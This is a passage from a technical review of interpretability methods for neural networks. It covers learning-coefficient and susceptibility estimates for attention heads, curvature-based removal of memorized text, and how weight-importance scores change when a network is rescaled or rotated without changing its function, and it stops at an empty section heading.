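where L is the loss. The first term makes high-loss settings unlikely, and the second keeps the samples close to w*. The researcher chooses the strength of each, nβ and γ. The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), takes steps much like those of training but adds random noise to each one. The estimate is the average rise in loss over the samples, multiplied by nβ.

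We can see why this works by ignoring the second term and taking a loss of kw². The sampler moves a shorter distance when k is large, and the average rise in loss is 1/(2nβ) for any k. Multiplying by nβ gives the correct answer of ½.

But the second term matters in practice. With it, a direction of curvature h contributes ½ · nβh/(nβh + γ). At the settings used in one of the main studies, nβ = 30 and γ = 200, a direction with a curvature of 100 contributes 0.47, close to the ideal ½, while a direction with a curvature of 1 contributes only 0.07. Across fairly flat directions, the estimate is nearly proportional to the curvature, so it behaves much like the second-derivative scores it is meant to improve on.

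### How attention heads specialize

A single local learning coefficient for a whole network can't show where a function is located. Wang, Hoogland and colleagues narrowed the measure by letting only one attention head's weights vary while the rest stayed fixed, and by measuring the loss on a particular kind of data, such as computer code (*Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, 2024).

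They applied this to a two-layer, attention-only transformer with about three million weights and eight heads in each layer. They plotted each head's coefficient over 50,000 training steps, and the curves started out alike and then diverged. A standard clustering algorithm, which had no information about what the heads did, sorted the second layer's curves into two groups, one for the two induction heads and one for the six "multigram" heads, which predict common sequences of tokens, including some with gaps, such as "prevent … from". Among the multigram heads, those with higher coefficients had memorized more sequences. This fits the idea that the coefficient measures how much information a head holds.

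The two induction heads had nearly identical final coefficients on ordinary text, but one had a clearly higher coefficient on code. Wang and colleagues then ablated each head and looked at the predictions that worsened most. For the head with the higher coefficient, these involved more punctuation and special characters, as one would expect if it had partly specialized in code.

The method also led them to a circuit they had not known about. They measured the loss against the predictions of a one-layer transformer, which can learn only simple sequences, and found that the first layer's multigram heads lost information about these sequences late in training. They suspected that the heads had started to support the second layer instead. Path patching, a form of activation patching that follows one route through the network, supported this for nested brackets by showing that a bracket-matching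 head in the second layer came to depend on the multigram heads in the first.

This is good evidence that the coefficient tracks real differences between heads, but weaker evidence that higher-order structure is responsible. The Hessian trace, which adds up the curvatures within a head, also separated some of the types, though its curves were noisier and one induction head looked much like the multigram heads. The final ranking of the heads by Hessian trace was similar to the ranking by coefficient. The effect of γ may explain part of that similarity.

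Wang and colleagues also learned less from the coefficients about the finished network than about how it developed. They needed the curves from training to cluster the heads confidently, and most published models don't come with these curves. They chose the number of clusters by eye, although mostly the same clusters appeared in three other training runs.

### Susceptibilities

A coefficient measures how much information a head holds, and researchers then have to work out what that information is for. In *Structural Inference*, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to find that purpose more directly by measuring how each head responds to a change in the data.

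Suppose one mixes a little code into the training text. The low-loss region around the trained weights shifts slightly, which changes how much the loss typically rises when a head's weights move. The susceptibility χ is the rate of this change. Baker and colleagues showed that it can be computed from samples on the original data:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL).

Here φ is the rise in the ordinary loss when only the head's weights move, and ΔL is the loss on the new data minus the loss on the original data, at the same sampled weights. The covariance is positive if the two tend to be high together.

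The "new data" can be a single token in its context. Suppose three random changes to a head raise the overall loss by 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03, and raise the loss on one token by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 more than they raise the overall loss. The covariance is about 0.0007, so χ is about −0.0007. Changes that damage the head also damage this prediction, which suggests that the head helps to make it. A positive χ suggests that the head works against the prediction. Before interpreting the signs, Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average χ from its values, because a constant unrelated to the token can shift all of them.

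They computed susceptibilities for the same small transformer, using 20,000 tokens from each of more than a dozen kinds of text. This gave a table with a row for each token and a column for each head. They then applied principal component analysis to each layer separately to find the main patterns of variation.

The first component affected all the heads in a layer alike and mostly distinguished the starts of words from their ends. It accounted for 95.3% of the variance in the first layer and 99.1% in the second. The second component accounted for only 1.8% and 0.4%, but it picked out the induction circuit. Its loadings were positive on five heads and negative on all the others. The five were both induction heads, the two previous-token heads that feed into them, and a current-token head that earlier work had also assigned to the circuit. In the data, this component contrasted repeated sequences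 with word endings.

This component was stable when Baker and colleagues drew new samples of tokens, and it picked out the induction circuit in all four networks they trained. Both results are evidence that it isn't noise, even though it explains only 0.4% of the variance. There are 127 ways to divide eight heads into two groups, so a match in both layers is unlikely to be chance. The third component gave a less clear result, partly matching heads that an earlier study had linked to closing brackets.

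However, Baker and colleagues already knew which heads belonged to the circuit. Without that knowledge, it would have been harder to see that a component with so little variance was the one to look at. The result shows that these heads respond to the same kind of text, which is a clue to a circuit. But because the researchers analysed the layers separately, it doesn't show that the induction heads read what the previous-token heads write.

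For the two heads and two kinds of text they compared in detail, Baker and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's susceptibility and the change in its loss after ablating the head. They take this as a sign that susceptibilities carry new information, but it could also mean that susceptibilities are a poor guide to what a head does for an individual prediction. The two measures need not agree, because small random changes and complete removal are different interventions. Still, the result is worrying for anyone who wants to use susceptibilities to choose weights for ablation.

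Later work has applied the method to training. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) averages susceptibilities over all tokens that fit a pattern to follow the induction circuit as it forms across four checkpoints. *Patterning* (2026) uses susceptibilities to connect training data to internal structure, and the local learning coefficient to indicate which of several equally accurate solutions Bayesian learning would favour.

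### Cost, settings and the choice of groups

Sampling is expensive because each group of weights needs its own run. For the three-million-weight transformer, the token-level susceptibilities took 16 A100 processors 50 hours each. Baker and colleagues also tested all 384 attention heads in each of two larger models. This cost about $2,000 for the model with 410 million weights and $5,000 for the one with 1.4 billion. A laboratory can afford this, but it covers only individual heads at a single checkpoint. Testing all 73,536 pairs of heads in the same way would cost nearly 200 times as much.

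The sampler's settings are a more basic problem. SGLD isn't guaranteed to converge, and *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) notes that convergence is hard to check when the true coefficient is unknown. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) reports that its estimates needed tuning just to be numerically stable. Wang and colleagues have some confidence in the order of their coefficients but don't vouch for the values. Baker and colleagues call the effect of the settings on susceptibilities "poorly understood". If changing γ can change which directions count, a ranking of heads should include evidence that it holds when γ changes.

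Researchers also have to choose the groups in advance. Attention heads are a natural choice, but VPD found a previous-token function that spans several heads, and scoring each head separately would split it up. The coefficient is defined for any set of directions, so researchers could measure it for learned parameter components instead, but then the decomposition would already have found the groups.

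### Using degeneracy to find the groups

Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024), in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability*, proposed a way to get the groups from the landscape itself. They first replaced the training loss in the coefficient with a behavioural loss, the average squared difference between the original network's outputs and those of the changed network. They did this because two settings of the weights with equal training loss can make different mistakes and so compute different functions. The trained weights always minimize the behavioural loss, even if training stopped early.

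They also stopped taking ε to zero, because a real network carries some noise that needs no explanation. With a loss of 0.0001w² + w⁴, for example, the weight counts as one effective parameter when ε is very small, but as half a parameter when ε is large enough for the fourth-order term to dominate. The number of effective parameters therefore depends on how much change in the output one ignores, and they leave open how to choose that amount.

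They then identified three sources of freedom in a network's weights:

- **Redundant activations.** If two inputs to a layer are always equal, one can add any amount to the weight on the first and subtract it from the weight on the second. This can be done separately for every output of the layer.
- **Redundant gradients.** If the network's output depends on only some combinations of a layer's outputs, the weights that feed the other combinations matter less or not at all.
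- **Synchronized neurons.** If two ReLU neurons are always on or off together, the network can mix their signals before the ReLU and unmix them afterwards.

Removing this freedom should leave a simpler description of the same function. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues also gave a heuristic argument that the description should divide into modules. If two parts of a network don't interact, changing the weights in one can't reduce the freedom in the other, whereas the freedoms of interacting parts can conflict, as in the (ab)² example. A network made of separate modules should therefore have more freedom in total, and singular learning theory predicts that learning favours such networks. If modules are circuits, one could find them by dividing the network where the interactions are weakest. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues acknowledged that real tasks might have few good modular solutions, in which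 case the argument would fail.

Bushnaq, Heimersheim and colleagues (2024) tested a practical version in a companion paper, *The Local Interaction Basis*. They rotated each layer's activations to remove directions that hardly vary or hardly affect the next layer, and aligned the remaining directions so that each would interact with as few others as possible. They measured the interactions with integrated gradients and used a clustering algorithm to look for modules.

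In a small image classifier and a transformer trained on modular addition, this method isolated the relevant features better than principal component analysis did. In GPT-2 small and a one-million-weight story-writing model, it made no substantial improvement. The interactions remained dense and the features were no easier to interpret.

The method clearly failed on language models, but this doesn't refute the theory behind it. The method assumes that a layer has no more features than dimensions, which rules out superposition. It also handles only the first two sources of freedom. Several of the same researchers later developed the parameter decompositions described in the previous section, which allow more components than dimensions.

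### Curvature directions and memorization

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) studied the largest model in this line of work, using second derivatives alone. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they used K-FAC to sort directions in weight matrices by curvature, and asked whether memorized text relies on different directions from general abilities.

Earlier studies found that the loss is sharply curved around memorized examples. Merullo and colleagues argue that, when curvature is averaged over many examples, the directions that hold memories have lower curvature than the directions many examples share. Suppose each of 1,000 examples has a private direction with a curvature of 100 on that example and 0 on the others, while one shared direction has a curvature of 1 on every example. On average, each private direction has a curvature of 0.1, a tenth of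 the shared direction's.

To find the directions, they ran about 20 million tokens through the language model OLMo-2 7B. K-FAC gives input directions and output directions for each matrix, and each pair of one input and one output direction forms a rank-one direction with its own curvature. They edited two of the MLP matrices in three late layers. They kept the highest-curvature pairs that together made up 60% of the total curvature and removed the rest.

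The table shows how often the model could still recite memorized text exactly, and includes two other methods for comparison. BalancedSubnet learns which individual weights to switch off, using examples of text to forget. Singular value decomposition (SVD) removes the weakest directions of the weight matrices and uses no gradients.

| Edit | Passages from training data | Historical quotations | Perplexity |
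|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9% | 99.9% | 19.04 |
| BalancedSubnet | 6.0% | 60.0% | 23.59 |
| K-FAC | 3.4% | 16.1% | 22.84 |
| SVD | 3.0% | 17.5% | 22.49 |

The quotations are the better test because BalancedSubnet was not trained on them. By switching off individual weights, BalancedSubnet suppressed the kind of text it was trained on but left most of the quotations intact. Removing directions suppressed both. This favours directions over single weights, although BalancedSubnet's use of training examples may also explain why it generalized poorly.

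SVD did almost as well as K-FAC in this model, so much of the benefit may come from removing weak directions of any kind, rather than from using curvature to choose them. K-FAC had a clearer advantage in a one-billion-weight model, where it reduced exact recitation of the quotations to 27.7%, compared with 39.6% for SVD.

The edit affected other abilities unevenly. The model scored 95–106% of its original performance on logical reasoning and 93–99% on questions with the source text supplied. It scored 74–86% when it had to recall the facts itself, and 66–74% on mathematics. In one word problem, the edited model reasoned exactly as before until the last step, where it added 20, 80 and 160 and got 220. Recall of rare facts declined much more than recall of common ones.

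A low importance score may mean only that few examples in the data use the function involved. Arithmetic, for example, depends on directions that have low curvature on general text, so a Fisher score averaged over that text can rank them as expendable even though removing them does serious damage.

The division is too coarse to identify a circuit. Merullo and colleagues compared broad bands, such as the top tenth and bottom half of directions by curvature, and found moderate differences between them. At one layer, memorized text activated the bottom half 23% more strongly than other text did, while other text activated the top tenth 26% more strongly. Recitation, rare facts and arithmetic all draw on the low-curvature directions, and curvature alone doesn't show which ones serve which ability.

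## Do the scores describe the function or the way it is written?

Ablation scores failed the invariance test on the pentagon, because rotating it changed the scores but not the network's output. Real networks allow many more changes that leave the output the same, and a score can be invariant to some of them but not others.

### Ways to rewrite a network

The simplest change is to swap two neurons or two attention heads in a layer, along with all the weights that lead into and out of them. Importance scores pass this test because each score moves with its weight and only the labels change.

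Rescaling has more serious effects. For any positive c, ReLU(cz) equals c·ReLU(z), so you can multiply the weights and bias that feed a ReLU neuron by c, divide the weights that leave it by c, and get the same output. Many current language models instead use SwiGLU MLP layers, which multiply the output of an "up" projection by a gating signal and pass the result to a "down" projection. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, points out that the same rescaling works between the up and down projections if the gate is unchanged.

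Attention heads allow much more freedom. Attention scores depend on the query matrix W_Q and the key matrix W_K only through their product, W_Q W_Kᵀ, so one can apply any invertible matrix to the queries and cancel it on the keys. The value matrix, which determines what a head reads from each position, and the output matrix, which writes the result to the residual stream, also matter only through their product. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025) lists both freedoms for every head. In a head with 128 dimensions, each freedom has 128 × 128 = 16,384 free numbers.

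Rotary position embedding restricts the query-key pair, because a change of basis must not interfere with its rotations of coordinate pairs. According to *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* (2026), this leaves one rotation and one scale factor for each pair of coordinates, or 128 free numbers in a 128-dimensional head. Many models also share one set of keys among several query heads, which must then change basis together. In a layer with 32 query heads and 8 sets of keys, the two restrictions reduce the free numbers from 524,288 to 1,024. Rotary embedding doesn't restrict the value-output pair, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) uses the remaining freedom there to help store models at lower precision.

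One can also rotate the entire residual stream by a rotation matrix Q. If a layer reads from the stream with a matrix W_in and writes to it with W_out, *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the layer can use W_in Qᵀ and Q W_out instead. Qᵀ undoes the rotation before the nonlinearity, and Q reapplies it to the layer's output. Which rotations work depends on how the model normalizes the stream before each layer. RMSNorm divides a vector by its root-mean-square size, which no rotation changes, so every rotation works once RMSNorm's own weights are merged into the next matrix. LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so a rotation must leave the direction (1, 1, …, 1) unchanged.

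The neurons inside an MLP layer can't be rotated freely like this. *Change-of-Basis Pruning via Rotational Invariance* (2025) notes that rotating them preserves the function only if the nonlinearity is rotation-invariant, and ReLU is not. This makes a single MLP neuron a meaningful unit, unlike a single coordinate of the residual stream or of a head's values, though the neuron's scale and its position in the layer are still arbitrary.

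Engineers routinely make such changes. Kim's examples are compression tools that rescale neighbouring layers before rounding the weights, and a pruning method that rotates the residual stream before deleting rows and columns.

### Two small examples

Suppose a network multiplies its input x by a weight a and then by a weight b. Its output y has a normal distribution with mean bax and variance 1, and the average of x² is 1. The derivative of the log-probability of y with respect to a is (y − bax)·bx, and the average of its square is b². The same calculation for b gives a².

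With a = b = 1, both diagonal Fisher scores are 1. With a = 2 and b = ½, the network computes the same function, but the scores are ¼ and 4, which differ by a factor of 16.

Saliency multiplies each Fisher score by half the squared weight. The result is ½a²b² for both weights, which equals ½ before and after the change. This makes sense because deleting either weight always reduces the mean output to zero.

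But saliency fails when the change mixes weights instead of rescaling them. Let x have two uncorrelated coordinates, each with an average square of 1, and let y = BAx plus noise of variance 1 in each coordinate. If A and B are identity matrices, the network passes each input to its own output. The saliencies of the four entries of A are ½, 0, 0 and ½, which shows the two separate channels.

Rotating the hidden layer by 45° replaces A with RA and B with BRᵀ, which leaves the output unchanged. Every entry of A is now 0.71 or −0.71, and all four saliencies are ¼, so the saliencies no longer show that the network keeps its two inputs apart. The diagonal Fisher scores of A, which changed in the first example, are 1 for every entry before and after the rotation, so they don't show the two channels in either case.

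A better approximation would not change the scores, because the output is linear in A. Deleting one of the rotated entries does change the output by ¼ of a nat, so ablating the weights one by one would give the same four equal numbers.

### The full Fisher matrix and its diagonal

The full Fisher matrix changes in a consistent way. Suppose a rewriting turns the weights θ into θ′, and J is the matrix of derivatives of the new weights with respect to the old ones. Ahmed, Sarmah and Dutta (2026), in *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD Toward Flat Minima*, give the rule:

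F′ = J⁻ᵀ F J⁻¹.

A small change δ in the old weights corresponds to Jδ in the new ones. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, show that the two factors of J then cancel, so (Jδ)ᵀF′(Jδ) = δᵀFδ. The calculated effect of a given change on the output is therefore the same for both versions of the network.

In the first example, the full matrix is [[1, 1], [1, 1]] at a = b = 1. With J = diag(2, ½), the rule gives [[¼, 1], [1, 4]] for the rescaled network. Raising a by 0.1 in the original network corresponds to raising it by 0.2 in the rescaled one. The predicted divergence is ½ · 1 · 0.1² = 0.005 nats in the original and ½ · ¼ · 0.2² = 0.005 nats in the rescaled network.

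The diagonal loses this consistency because it compares the effects of equal changes to the stored weights, and those changes are no longer equal when the same function is written another way. If the rewriting only rescales weights, it divides each score by the square of that weight's scale factor, so someone who knew the factors could undo the effect.

When the rewriting mixes weights, the diagonal alone isn't enough to undo it. For example, suppose two weights lead from one input to two hidden units. If both units feed a single output with weights of 1, the Fisher matrix for the pair is [[1, 1], [1, 1]]. If they feed separate outputs, it is [[1, 0], [0, 1]]. The diagonal is (1, 1) in both networks. Rotating the hidden units by 45° in one direction changes the diagonal to (2, 0) in the first network but leaves it at (1, 1) in the second. The result depends on the off-diagonal entries, which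 a researcher who kept only the diagonal no longer has.

Ahmed and colleagues use the rule to define a measure of sharpness, the trace of F⁻¹H (where H is the Hessian), that is the same in every version. They acknowledge that the diagonal estimate in their experiments is only approximately invariant, and suggest structured approximations such as K-FAC when closer invariance is needed.

Even the exact formula has a problem, because it needs the inverse F⁻¹, which exists only if every direction in parameter space affects the output. Whenever the weights can be rewritten continuously, some direction doesn't. In the first example, raising a and lowering b by the same tiny amount leaves their product almost unchanged, and F multiplied by (1, −1) is zero. Kristiadi and colleagues note that the Fisher matrix has no inverse when a network has more weights than it needs, and that in practice people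 add a small constant to the matrix's diagonal. Unless that constant changes along with the weights, the scores again depend on the basis.

### Kim's audits

Kim tested how far these effects extend in trained transformers. After rewriting a model without changing the function it computes, Kim checked that the outputs still matched, apart from rounding. Kim then scored the attention heads in both versions and compared the rankings and any decisions based on them, such as which heads to prune.

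The raw score of a head is the size of the loss gradient for a pair of matrices, either query and key or value and output. Dividing one matrix by c and multiplying the other by c has the opposite effect on their gradients, so the squared score becomes

S² = αc² + β/c²,

where α and β are the squared sizes of the two gradients before the change. This has a minimum but no maximum. One can therefore give each head any score above its minimum, and by choosing a separate c for each head, one can put the heads in any order at all. That is Kim's main theorem. It requires only that the heads can be rescaled independently and that no gradient is zero.

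For example, suppose one head has α = β = 1 and another has α = β = 4. Their squared scores are 2 and 8. Rescaling the first head with c = 3 raises its squared score to about 9.1, so it now ranks above the second head, even though no prediction has changed. The same argument applies to the diagonal Fisher summed over a head's weights, since squared derivatives scale in the same way.

Kim carried out this construction on a layer of DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and exactly reversed the ranking of its 12 heads. The scale factors ranged from 0.159 to 4.53. No prediction changed, and no output score moved by more than 0.00001.

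The wider test consisted of 66 audits on individual layers of BERT and three related models. The rescaling factors ranged from 0.125 to 10, and again no prediction changed. The median overlap between the top three heads before and after rescaling was one third, so rescaling typically replaced two of the three. Two random choices of three heads from a layer's 12 would overlap by a quarter on average, so the median was only slightly above chance. Median overlaps were also one third in GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large, and one half in TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights.

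The largest difference was in an ELECTRA classifier that judged whether film reviews were positive. Kim ranked its 144 heads by gradient size, once with the original weights and once with rescaled weights, and removed the lowest 22 each time. The two sets shared 18 heads, but accuracy fell from 95.18% to 50.92% with the original ranking and only to 94.84% with the rescaled one. Guessing would score about 50%.

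Removing heads according to the ranking from the original weights ruined the model. That ranking removed every head in the final layer, while the ranking from the rescaled weights left two of them. So the original weights can give a worse ranking than the rescaled ones. However, this test had the largest gap of the 14 and used the widest range of rescaling factors.

### Scores that do not change

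Kim proposes several remedies. One is to rescale each pair of matrices to equal norms before scoring, which turns (2, ½) in the first example back into (1, 1). Another is to multiply the size of a matrix by the size of its gradient, which cancels the scale factor much as saliency does. A third is to remove a head's output and measure how much the model's outputs change. In all 66 audits, each of these remedies gave the same top three heads before and after rescaling.

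Balancing and multiplying don't cover every invertible change of basis. To cover them all, Kim derives a score from the gradient with respect to the product of the two matrices. A change of basis doesn't alter this product, so the score stays the same too. The table compares the options for a value-output pair.

| Score | What receives a score | Same after rescaling | Same after any change of basis |
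|---|---|---|---|
| Diagonal Fisher or squared gradient | One weight | No | No |
| Saliency | One weight | Yes | No |
| Matrix size times gradient size | One matrix | Yes | No |
| Gradient size after balancing | One head | Yes | No |
| Gradient with respect to the product | One pair of matrices | Yes | Yes |
| Effect of removing the head's output | One head | Yes | Yes |

The scores that pass both tests apply to a whole pair or a whole head because the choice of basis within a value-output pair is free. Changing the basis can spread one weight's role over many weights, so a single-weight score within the pair doesn't describe anything fixed.

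Invariance alone also doesn't make scores useful, since giving every head the same score would pass every test in the table without showing which heads matter. After balancing, pruning removed the same heads from both versions of ELECTRA, but Kim warns that a shared choice can still be a bad one. In another experiment, Kim pruned 28 heads from a RoBERTa model in four rounds, recomputing the scores each time. Accuracy ended at 89.22% with the original weights and 89.95% with the rescaled ones. Balancing made the result reproducible, but accuracy was slightly lower, at 88.24%.

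### Does this matter for ordinary models?

Scale factors of 10 are far from what training normally produces. Kim measured eight public text and image models and found that balancing their heads required factors between 0.837 and 1.077. The most extreme of these would change a Fisher score by a factor of only about 1.4. Theory helps explain this: when training takes very small steps, the difference between the squared norms of two paired matrices stays constant, so a pair that starts out small and balanced remains close to balanced. Fine-tuning DistilBERT for three epochs left its typical imbalance unchanged to three decimal places.

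Milder rescaling, with factors between 0.5 and 2, still has an effect. The average top-three overlap in DistilBERT was 0.79. Pruning two versions of RoBERTa rescaled within this range gave accuracies 17.9 percentage points apart on a paraphrase recognition task, but less than one point apart on the film reviews. Kim recommends this range as the closest match to public models, but it is considerably wider than the range found in the eight models. The RoBERTa pruning experiment, where original and balanced weights ended one point apart, is a better guide to the damage from natural imbalance. Rescaling therefore looks like a modest problem for a model straight out of training, and a larger one for a model that someone has rescaled to compress it.

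Changes of basis are harder to dismiss than rescaling. Two paired matrices have an obvious neutral scale, where their norms are equal, but no rotation of the residual stream is more neutral than another. In *DenoiseRotator*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2025) used this freedom to alter importance scores deliberately, training rotations of the residual stream and of each layer's values to concentrate the scores in fewer weights. The rotations affected the model's output only after pruning.

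They then deleted half of the weights in Qwen2.5 7B, which has a perplexity of 6.85 when intact. Deleting the smallest weights raised perplexity to 198.88 in the original basis but only to 9.27 in the rotated one. With a rule equivalent to ranking weights by their saliency for each layer's output, perplexity was 8.61 in the original basis and 7.93 in the rotated one. The comparison slightly favours the rotated model, which keeps an additional unpruned matrix in every layer, but that can't explain the gap between 198.88 and 9.27. The number of weights a model seems to need therefore depends heavily on the basis, and the basis produced by training was not the one in which the fewest weights matter.

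One can reply that the scores still describe the particular set of weights that training produced. This is a good answer for pruning, because an engineer has to delete numbers that the model actually stores. Yao, Li and Liu (2026), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, accept the reply but say that it narrows the claim. A quantity that differs between equivalent sets of weights is a property of those weights and of the training run that produced them. To claim more, researchers have to show that the quantity is stable across random seeds and training runs, which they rarely do.

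Training could also favour some bases over others. Adam adjusts the step size for each weight separately, so it behaves differently in a rotated basis, and this might align functions with individual weights. If that happened reliably, scores on single weights would be informative even though they fail the invariance test. The results of Gu and colleagues suggest that any alignment is far from complete.

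### Invariance in the other three views

Measuring activations instead of weights has the same problem, because activations also depend on the choice of basis. Suppose a head has two keys, (1, 0, 1, 0) and (1, 0, −1, 0), whose cosine similarity is 0. If we multiply the first two coordinates of every key by 3 and divide the same coordinates of every query by 3, all the attention scores stay the same, even with rotary embedding, but the cosine similarity of the two keys becomes 0.8.

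Yao and colleagues show that the lengths and principal components of queries and keys also depend on the basis. They give the example of KeyDiff, which saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. It could discard different tokens in two models that compute the same function. This undermines explanations of KeyDiff's success that rely on the geometry of the keys, though it doesn't make KeyDiff a bad method.

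The only changes available in the residual stream are rotations, which preserve angles and lengths. Sparse autoencoders are also safer there, because their training loss measures squared distance, which rotations preserve too. Rescaling a head's values unevenly would make the same loss weight some errors more than others, and an autoencoder could learn different features.

A rotation alone can still change the result of a measurement that treats coordinates separately. Karasan (2026), in *Representation Measurements Under Function-Preserving Reparameterizations*, studied parallel analysis, which counts the principal components in a set of activations that are larger than chance would produce. The method estimates the chance level by shuffling each coordinate independently. If all the variation lies along one coordinate, shuffling doesn't change its variance, so the component doesn't exceed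 the chance level and the count is zero. If a rotation spreads the same variation over three coordinates, shuffling destroys the correlation between them, so with enough data the component exceeds the chance level and the count is one.

Karasan tested five language models, with between 0.5 and 1.7 billion weights, on passages from three question-answering data sets. In the median comparison, rotating the residual stream changed the count for 79% of passages, typically by 2 on a count of nearly 40. But the counts fed into a score for deciding whether a passage contained the evidence needed to answer a question, and that decision changed in 26% of cases. Reshuffling with a new random seed and no rotation changed none of 1,200 decisions. Two alternative scores based only on dot products between activations stayed the same under rotation, to within rounding error, and were about as good at recognizing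 the evidence.

Activation patching avoids these difficulties when it replaces the whole output of a component, since that is the same intervention in any basis. Attribution patching also avoids them. It multiplies the change in an activation by the gradient, and by Kristiadi and colleagues' rules, a change of basis affects these two factors in opposite ways, so their product stays the same. The result of patching a single coordinate of the residual stream, however, depends on the basis.

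In principle, removing a learned parameter component also has the same effect whichever basis the weights are written in, because each component is a complete matrix or set of matrices and can change basis along with the weights. A new training run in a different basis might still produce different components.

The true local learning coefficient doesn't depend on the scale of the weights, as the comparison between w² and 100w² showed, but its estimate does, because the sampler penalizes Euclidean distance from the trained weights. Multiplying a weight by 10 and dividing its partner by 10 leaves the network's function unchanged, but reduces the curvature along the first weight by a factor of 100. This can remove most of that direction's contribution to the estimate.

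## Can one number per weight separate functions that share weights?

Even if researchers agreed on one basis for a network and scored every weight in it, it would still be unclear whether the scores could separate functions that share weights, because a weight that serves two functions gets one score for both.

### A weight that serves two features

Suppose features x₁ and x₂ never occur together and share one hidden unit, h = u₁x₁ + u₂x₂, with u₁ = 1 and u₂ = −1. A weight g = 1 scales this unit. The network's two outputs are normally distributed with variance 1 and means ReLU(gh) and ReLU(−gh). When x₁ is 1, the first mean is 1 and the second is 0. When x₂ is 1, the means are swapped. The network therefore passes on both features correctly through the single weight g. Olah and colleagues used the same arrangement in their doubling network, but here it also matters how often each feature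 occurs.

Let x₁ be active on 9% of inputs and x₂ on 1%, each with value 1 when active. For outputs of this kind, the diagonal Fisher is the average over inputs of the squared rate at which the means change with the weight. That rate is 1 when either feature is active and 0 on the other 90% of inputs, where h is zero and g has no effect. The Fisher score of g is therefore 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.10.

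A weight of 1 that carries a single feature, active on 10% of inputs, also scores 0.10, so no threshold or rescaling of the scores can separate the two weights. Saliency is 0.05 for both, and ablating either one changes the output by exactly 0.05 nats per input on average. The scores correctly show that the output depends equally on the two weights, but they don't show how many functions use each weight.

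This happens because the Fisher score adds up over functions. Ten features, each active on 1% of inputs, would also give g a score of 0.10. The weight's value isn't a sum over the features, since each feature needs the full value. Olah and colleagues suspect that when a network compresses several functions into one weight, the functions sometimes combine more like a maximum than a sum.

The score also depends on how often the network uses a function. The weight u₁ serves only x₁ and scores 0.09, while u₂ serves only x₂ and scores 0.01. Keeping only the weights that score above 0.05 preserves g and u₁ but deletes u₂, so the network can no longer represent x₂. Yet losing u₂ does as much damage when x₂ occurs as losing u₁ does when x₁ occurs. Merullo and colleagues saw something similar in a real model, where arithmetic depended on directions that looked expendable on general text.

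The full Fisher matrix contains much of what the diagonal leaves out. For the weights (u₁, u₂, g), it is

F = 0.09 · (1, 0, 1)(1, 0, 1)ᵀ + 0.01 · (0, 1, −1)(0, 1, −1)ᵀ.

Each term corresponds to one feature and shows which weights that feature uses. The cross term is 0.09 between u₁ and g, −0.01 between u₂ and g, and zero between u₁ and u₂, so the matrix shows two groups of weights, (u₁, g) and (u₂, g), that share g. The diagonal, (0.09, 0.01, 0.10), has only one number per weight and doesn't show these groups.

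### Scoring each task separately

An obvious remedy is to compute the score separately on the inputs where each feature is active.

| Weight | Fisher on all inputs | Fisher on inputs with x₁ | Fisher on inputs with x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| u₁ | 0.09 | 1 | 0 |
| u₂ | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |
| g | 0.10 | 1 | 1 |

The rare feature no longer scores low, and the table shows that both features use g and that each also has one weight of its own. There is evidence that in real networks, too, scores for a single task pick out weights the task needs. *PACT* (2026) studies model merging, which combines several fine-tuned copies of a model into one. It scored a copy's weights on that copy's own task, then disturbed some of them with the changes that fine-tuning had made for a different task. Disturbing high-scoring weights easily damaged performance, while disturbing low-scoring ones had little effect.

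But g still has the same score for both features, like the shared weight in the doubling network, and changing g changes both functions. For example, raising it to 1.2 strengthens both outputs. *Understanding and Enforcing Weight Disentanglement in Task Arithmetic* (2026) describes this problem in general. To first order, fine-tuning on one task disturbs another by the product of the weight changes and the other task's gradient. If both tasks rely on the same feature, this product is generally not zero.

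Some sharing is unavoidable when features overlap. *Escaping Low-Dimensional Overlap* (2026) proves this when some change in the weights can produce each feature to within an error η. If we measure weight changes by their effects, the overlap between two features' weight directions is within 2η + η² of the overlap between the features. Neighbouring features in the pentagon overlap by 0.31, so with η = 0.05 their weight directions must overlap by at least 0.2.

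The amount of sharing that researchers find depends heavily on where they set the cut-off. *Unified Prediction and Planning via Conflict-Aware Disjoint Parameter Training* (2026) compares the weights that changed most when a network learned each of two tasks. Of the weights in either task's top 10%, 8.35% were in both. With the top 50%, the overlap was 39.25%. The researchers conclude that the tasks become more entangled as each uses more of the network. But two random selections would overlap by about 5% at the 10% cut-off and 33% at the 50% cut-off, so most of the increase comes from selecting more weights. Relative to chance, the two tasks overlap more at the 10% cut-off than at the 50% cut-off.

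Nearly all weights can look shared when the cut-off is lenient. *Task-specific Subnetwork Discovery in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Underwater Navigation* (2026) pruned two navigation networks for several tasks, removing about 13% of the weights from one and 33% from the other. Every task used 97–98% of the weights that remained, and only about 1.5% were specific to one task. The tasks were closely related, so the networks may really use mostly the same circuits for all of them. But a list of shared weights can't show how their use differs between tasks.

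Two tasks can have identical importance scores even though they use a network differently. The network described earlier uses the sum of two weights for some examples and their difference for others. Its diagonal Fisher is (1, 1) for both kinds of example, but the main directions of the full Fisher matrices are at right angles. *Unifying Detection and Adaptation in Task-Free Continual Learning* (2026) therefore measures how similar two tasks are by the overlap between such directions, instead of by one number per weight.

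Scoring weights by task also requires knowing the tasks in advance. That's reasonable when the goal is to protect or remove a known ability, but a search for unknown circuits is meant to discover what the tasks are.

### Scoring connections between features

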